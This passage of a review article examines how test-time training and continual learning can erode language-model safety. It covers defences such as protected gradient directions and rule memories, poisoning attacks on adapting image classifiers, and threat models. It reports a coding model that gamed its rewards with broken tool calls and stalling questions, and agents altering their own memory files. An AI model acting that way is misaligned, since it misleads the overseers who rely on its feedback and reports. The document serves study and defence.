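In test-time training, this rule might catch the compliant openings that users supply in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments, since these produce the largest gradients in a model that usually refuses. But a puzzle that the model can't yet solve may also produce a large gradient, and test-time training is supposed to learn from such examples. With only one request to train on, the provider can't choose an example with a moderate gradient and can only decide whether to skip the update.

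*SafeAnchor* protects particular directions in the weights instead. It takes 500 examples of good behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, and finds the changes to the LoRA weights that would affect those responses most. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect. If the columns of a matrix V hold these directions and g is the gradient of the new task, the update uses

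g̃ = g − VVᵀg

The method removes the part of the gradient that lies along the protected directions. It relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety, because applying it strictly in every layer made the model worse at the new tasks.

Two further safeguards cover changes that the projection misses. One is a KL penalty measured on the safety examples. The other is replay, or training on the safety examples again. After each task, the researchers test the model on 200 other harmful requests. If its refusal rate has dropped by more than 5% of its original value, they train it briefly on a mixture of safety examples and task data.

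This was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained on medicine, law and programming in turn. The safety score is the average of the model's scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Method | Safety score | Score on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA training | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Protected directions only | 82.4 | 60.8 |
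| Full *SafeAnchor* | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Most of the protection came from the protected directions. The KL penalty added 1.3 points, and monitoring with replay added 1.5. A Mistral model gave similar results, with a final safety score of 82.6 against 39.2 for plain training. These defences slowed the loss of safety but didn't stop it. When the researchers added finance and science tasks, the Llama model's score fell to 81.6, a drop of about two points per task.

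The experiments with *SafeAnchor* and with gradient selection both used ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data with supplied answers, so they don't show whether either method would withstand text chosen to weaken refusals, or work with rewards from a majority vote. Finding the protected directions also took about 12 minutes per task, far too long to repeat for every request. A system that returns to its original weights after each answer could find them once and reuse them. In a long TTRL run, the directions would probably go out of date, since *SafeAnchor* lost five points of safety when the researchers didn't recompute them.

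Resetting the weights after every request protects other users, but it happens too late to change the answer the attacker receives, as in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments, so resetting works best with a check such as the perplexity detector.

### Keeping the weights fixed

A system may be able to learn from attacks without changing its weights. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) store the lessons as written rules in an external memory, which starts empty. After each response, the model judges whether an attack has succeeded. If so, it writes a rule that describes the attack's method, such as a particular kind of role play, and instructs the system to refuse requests that use it.

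When a new prompt arrives, the model labels any attack method it recognises and retrieves at most two matching rules. The system then refuses firmly, refuses more gently or answers normally. Because each rule describes the method and not the harmful topic, one successful attack can help the system resist others that use the same method for different requests.

Hu and Hooi report that this defence substantially reduced attack success across four families of jailbreaks while preserving performance on harmless tasks, and that refusals of harmless prompts did not increase as the memory grew. The first attacks of a new kind can still succeed, and the researchers include them in their success rates. The model that answers the prompts also decides whether an attack has worked, so it can learn only from failures it detects. The researchers used a different model for the final evaluation to avoid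 grading the system by its own judgement.

A mistake in this memory is easier to contain than a bad weight update because people can read a rule and delete it. The rules only ever call for refusals, so a wrong one should make the system too cautious instead of more willing to help with something dangerous. But such a memory doesn't make the model better at mathematics, so it can replace test-time training for learning about attacks but not for improving reasoning. If a provider used both, the weight updates could change how well the model recognises attacks and follows its rules.

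Saglam and Kalogerias also leave the weights unchanged. Their method adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It tries small random changes, sends the resulting responses to OpenAI's moderation classifier, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the harm score. On 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, the number of flagged responses fell from 218 to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B. The optimisation took about 12 seconds per prompt for the Llama model and 21 for Gemma.

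The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the method adjusts the prompt until the classifier gives a low score, and the same classifier then counts the harmful responses. A different judge might still find some. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma did worse partly because its safety training was weaker, and they describe their method as amplifying existing safety training without fully replacing it. They didn't test it on a model that learns at test time. If updates had already weakened such a model's refusals, the method might have as little to amplify as it did in Gemma.

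## How exposed real systems are

To attack a system through test-time training, an outsider has to get enough text into the data it trains on to change the model. The changed weights must also still be in use when the model answers the request the outsider is targeting. Most commercial language models in late 2026 still have fixed weights, so they can't be attacked this way. Among systems that do learn from use, the easiest to influence usually affect the fewest other people.

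### Who can change the weights, and for whom

In a system that resets its weights after each request, the user can supply all the training text but affects only one answer. This temporary update adds little to what an attacker can already do with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and fine-tune privately. It adds more when a company keeps its model's weights secret.

Resetting protects other users only if the training text comes from the person making the request. Hardt and Sun's method trains on texts from a large index that are similar to the input, and Antonelli and colleagues list retrieved text as something an attacker might supply. If outsiders can add documents to the index, they may be able to influence updates made for other users.

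A company might instead keep a private copy of a model that learns from the company's work. Changes to the copy's weights persist, but an outsider can influence them only indirectly, for instance through emails that the company feeds to the model. This is easier when the model trains on little data. Khattar and colleagues mostly used 60 jailbreak prompts for every 100 mathematics problems. Matching that ratio would take 600 jailbreak prompts in a system that trains on 1,000 ordinary prompts, and 600,000 in a shared model that trains on a million, although success there would change the answers that every user gets.

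### Poisoned image classifiers

Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers that adapt to the pictures they receive. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked classifiers that process images in batches of 200. Many of these classifiers rescale each internal value z using its mean μ and standard deviation σ across the batch:

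z′ = (z − μ) / σ

A few extreme images can therefore change how the classifier processes all the others. Suppose 190 ordinary images give values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while ten malicious ones each give 10. The batch mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation about 2.4. An ordinary image with a value of 1 would have kept that value, but now it gets 0.21.

On a large set of damaged photographs, ten malicious images per batch let an attacker pick another image and, without altering it, make the classifier give it a specific wrong label in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On a set of smaller pictures, ten malicious images succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and it took 40 to raise the success rate above 80%. In a separate test on the large set, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on other people's photographs from 43–48% to 70–79%.

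The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current weights and could see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Most of the attacks used only the batch statistics, not the gradient updates. Language models usually normalise each token separately, so this method wouldn't work on a chatbot.

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) gave the attacker much less information. The attacker could send images but could not see the model's weights or outputs, and prepared most of the poisoned images on a separate model trained on similar data. In the paper's best-known result, ten poisoned images cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. That classifier adapted only its normalisation statistics, and the poisoned images were ordinary pictures with random noise added.

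The attack also worked on the rotation-based method from 2019, which does take gradient steps. A run of 100 poisoned images cut accuracy on blurred pictures by 37 points, to 27%. The damage was smaller when the poisoned images were mixed with ordinary ones. In a stream that was about half poisoned, accuracy on undamaged pictures was 88.5%, compared with 93.4% in a clean stream.

The order of the images also mattered. After 500 poisoned and 500 ordinary images, the classifier that adapts its statistics correctly labeled 66.2% of blurred pictures if the poisoned images came first, but 44.4% if they came last. In the first case, the ordinary images had repaired most of the damage. Cong and colleagues expect a similar recovery after any of their attacks, but point out that a temporary failure could still cause an accident.

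### The dispute over realistic attackers

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier work may have overstated the danger by assuming too powerful an attacker. In their setup, the attacker can know the model's original weights but not its current ones, can't see other users' images, and must add poisoned images while the model is serving those users.

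They adapted the earlier attacks to these rules and designed two of their own. One produces images that the model confidently misclassifies, and the other produces images that leave it uncertain among the wrong labels. The table gives percentage error rates on other users' images for a standard set of damaged pictures. Tent makes the model more confident, while CoTTA also averages the model's weights over time and restores some of the original ones.

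| Attack | Average of seven methods | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, adapted | 20.1 | 26.0 | 17.7 |
| Cong and colleagues, adapted | 21.7 | 33.8 | 16.6 |
| Su and colleagues, confident errors | 35.6 | 54.1 | 18.1 |
| Su and colleagues, uncertain errors | 36.3 | 73.9 | 17.5 |

The earlier attacks raised error by only two to three points on average, which supports the criticism. But the new attacks roughly doubled the average error under the same rules, so realistic limits on what an attacker knows don't make every system safe. The adaptation method matters at least as much as those limits, since the attack that ruined Tent barely affected CoTTA.

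The rules are also less strict than they seem. In all the main experiments, the attacker supplied half of the images, whereas 5% was enough for Wu and colleagues' insider. The attacker could also see the model's outputs on those images and use them to build an approximate copy of the model. Cong and colleagues' attacker had no such access, and Cong and colleagues had already tested mixed streams, so the criticism of unrealistic assumptions applies mainly to Wu and colleagues.

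Su and colleagues then added defences to a simple confidence-raising method. Without defences, their two attacks produced error rates of 54.1% and 73.9%. Skipping images the model was uncertain about lowered these to 46.2% and 35.9%. Training the model to give consistent answers to altered copies of an image lowered them to 24.0% and 20.1%. Adding a slow-moving average of the weights to guide the training resulted in rates of 20.2% and 19.8%, close to the error rate with no attack.

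Each training step counts for only 0.1% of that average, so a short burst of bad data hardly moves it, but a persistent attacker could still shift it. If the trained weights moved to a new position and stayed there, the average would cover 63% of the distance after 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

### Applying the same test to language models

The attacker in Khattar and colleagues' study needs no secret knowledge. The jailbreak prompts came from public collections, and the model trained on them alongside the mathematics problems, which fits Su and colleagues' rules. That much training on the jailbreak prompts is harder to achieve in practice, because the model trained on each one many times, whereas a live service might train on a prompt only once.

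The combined prompts required even more control, because the attacker in effect supplied the whole stream. The results don't show what would happen if such prompts made up 1% or 5% of a service's traffic. Khattar and colleagues warn that small shifts in the mix of prompts could make a continuously learning model less safe or worse at reasoning. This is plausible, but their main experiments involve large shifts.

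A system's exposure also depends on what the attacker wants. Plain jailbreak prompts mostly made the models refuse more, so they would be a poor way to obtain harmful answers. They would work better for sabotage, because they also reduced the models' accuracy in mathematics.

In Antonelli and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can easily supply enough data because each update uses only the attacker's own text. The experiments also give the attacker control over training, which is unrealistic because a provider would normally choose settings such as the learning rate. On Tinker, however, customers can set the learning rate themselves, and the attack cost less than two dollars.

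Both models attacked on Tinker have public weights, so the service provided cheap computing rather than access to anything secret. A similar service for a closed model would be a greater concern, but customers can already fine-tune some closed models. Transformer reports that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA. So an attacker may not need test-time training to change a closed model, although the provider may screen the data or the resulting model.

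### What companies run

Antonelli and colleagues found no dedicated commercial service for test-time training. Transformer considers it fortunate, for now, that companies keep the weights of their leading models fixed. It argues that if a model learned from every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its original training.

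Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, updates a shared model based on how people use it. In a post on what it calls real-time reinforcement learning, the company says it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its Composer model, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights and releases a new version every five hours. The rewards depend on signals such as whether a user keeps a suggested edit or sends a dissatisfied message afterwards. Daily Dose of DS, which publishes a course on reinforcement learning, dates this description to March 2026.

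This isn't test-time training in the narrow sense, because the model doesn't adapt to a request before answering it. But the new weights persist, all users share them, and the training signal comes from those users instead of known correct answers. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

The same summary reports that the model learned to exploit its rewards. It made broken tool calls (requests to other software) to avoid a negative reward, and it asked unnecessary questions to put off making edits. No attacker was involved, so a shared model can pick up bad habits simply because its feedback is an imperfect measure of good work.

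Someone who did want to influence such a model would have an advantage over the attackers in the TTRL experiments, who could supply only prompts while the model's own votes determined the reward. A user of a coding tool also supplies the feedback, and could reward bad work by keeping it.

The volume of data makes it difficult for an attacker to supply much of what a model trains on. If one training cycle uses two billion tokens over five hours, an attacker who wanted to supply 1% of them would need to submit 20 million, or more than 1,000 every second. But it is unclear how large a share the attacker would need. Few people ask a coding tool for anything dangerous, so a small number of prompts might have a large effect on how it responds to such requests.

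The attacker might also know something about the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, is based on Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. If Cursor updates Composer 2.5 in the same way, outsiders can study the weights it started from but not its current ones. Su and colleagues assume the attacker has similar knowledge.

Cursor runs each new version through a set of evaluations before releasing it, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. According to Daily Dose of DS, this is meant to catch regressions, where an update makes the model worse. These evaluations could stop a badly damaged version if they cover whatever the attacker changed.

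Other companies could build similar systems. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes how to connect a training framework to a live code-completion service. The framework receives requests, responses and users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions, and sends updated weights back to the service.

### Whether learning from use will spread

Dwarkesh Podcast's essay argues that AI companies will have to update weights from real use because much of what a worker needs to know can be learned only on the job. Developers can let a model attempt the same coding task thousands of times, but they can't rerun a court case or an election, so the model would have to learn such work from a few real attempts. The essay also estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users, and says this does little to improve the model.

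The opposing view is that a model can keep its experience in its context window. The publication Transformer reports that several models can take in one to two million tokens at once. It quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who expects scaling up current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI could transform society even if models never learn continually.

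Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the podcast that a model may do worse on contexts longer than those it was trained on. The essay takes this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't fully transfer to long ones. But developers might fix the problem by training on longer contexts, so the drop in performance is weak evidence that the weights must change.

The essay's stronger argument is that a context can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. Storing lessons in the weights compresses them, which may also help the model apply them to new situations. This is a reason to update a shared model, but it applies less to an assistant for one person, whose history might fit in the context.

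Some designs fall between the two. Google's Titans, which Transformer describes, keeps the main model frozen but has a small memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising. This limits how much of the system a bad update can change, but the memory still affects the output.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't remove the risk of lasting changes either. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) tested AI agents that save notes in files between conversations, using four models including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Routine chats led the agents to make risky changes to these files, most often to their stored memories. This also happened in 50 test cases based on real chatbot conversations. Such changes affect the agent that uses the files, whereas an update to a shared model affects everyone who uses it.

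### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test before release covers only the weights that the testers had. A partner at the law firm Trilegal argues in an opinion column in Mint that this limitation undermines current regulation. Regulators often treat a model's size or the computing power used to train it as a rough guide to its abilities, but a small model could become much more capable after release. The column cites an experiment in which a model with one billion weights went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% of them by training on notes it had written for itself.

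The column proposes that developers should be required to build safeguards that survive further training, while whoever deploys the model should be strictly liable for any harm that follows. It compares this to electricity supply, where the company's responsibility ends at the customer's meter. This division makes sense for a law firm that trains a private copy. But with a shared model, the developer may also do the later training, and one customer's prompts may cause harm to another.

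If a system resets its weights after each answer, each set of updated weights exists for only one request. The provider therefore has to test the update procedure by running it on many kinds of prompts and measuring refusals after each update. Antonelli and colleagues call for evaluations of this kind, which measure how well a model's safety training withstands changes to its weights.

A provider can test each version of a shared model before releasing it, but frequent releases make this harder. One version every five hours makes about 1,750 a year, so a test that wrongly rejected 1% of sound versions would reject 17 or 18 a year. The tests could also miss slow drift. Suppose the attack success rate starts near 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each version. A test with 100 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so comparing each version with the previous one would almost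 never reveal the change, even though the rate would rise by 14 points within a month. The provider could detect this rise by comparing each version with the original model.

The choice of tests also matters. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examined language models during continued training on false facts. The models first wrote coherent explanations of why the false facts were true, and their writing typically became repetitive and incoherent only after the 1,000th checkpoint. A provider that checked only for incoherent text would have released the earlier versions. Similarly, a provider that checked only coding ability could miss that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests.
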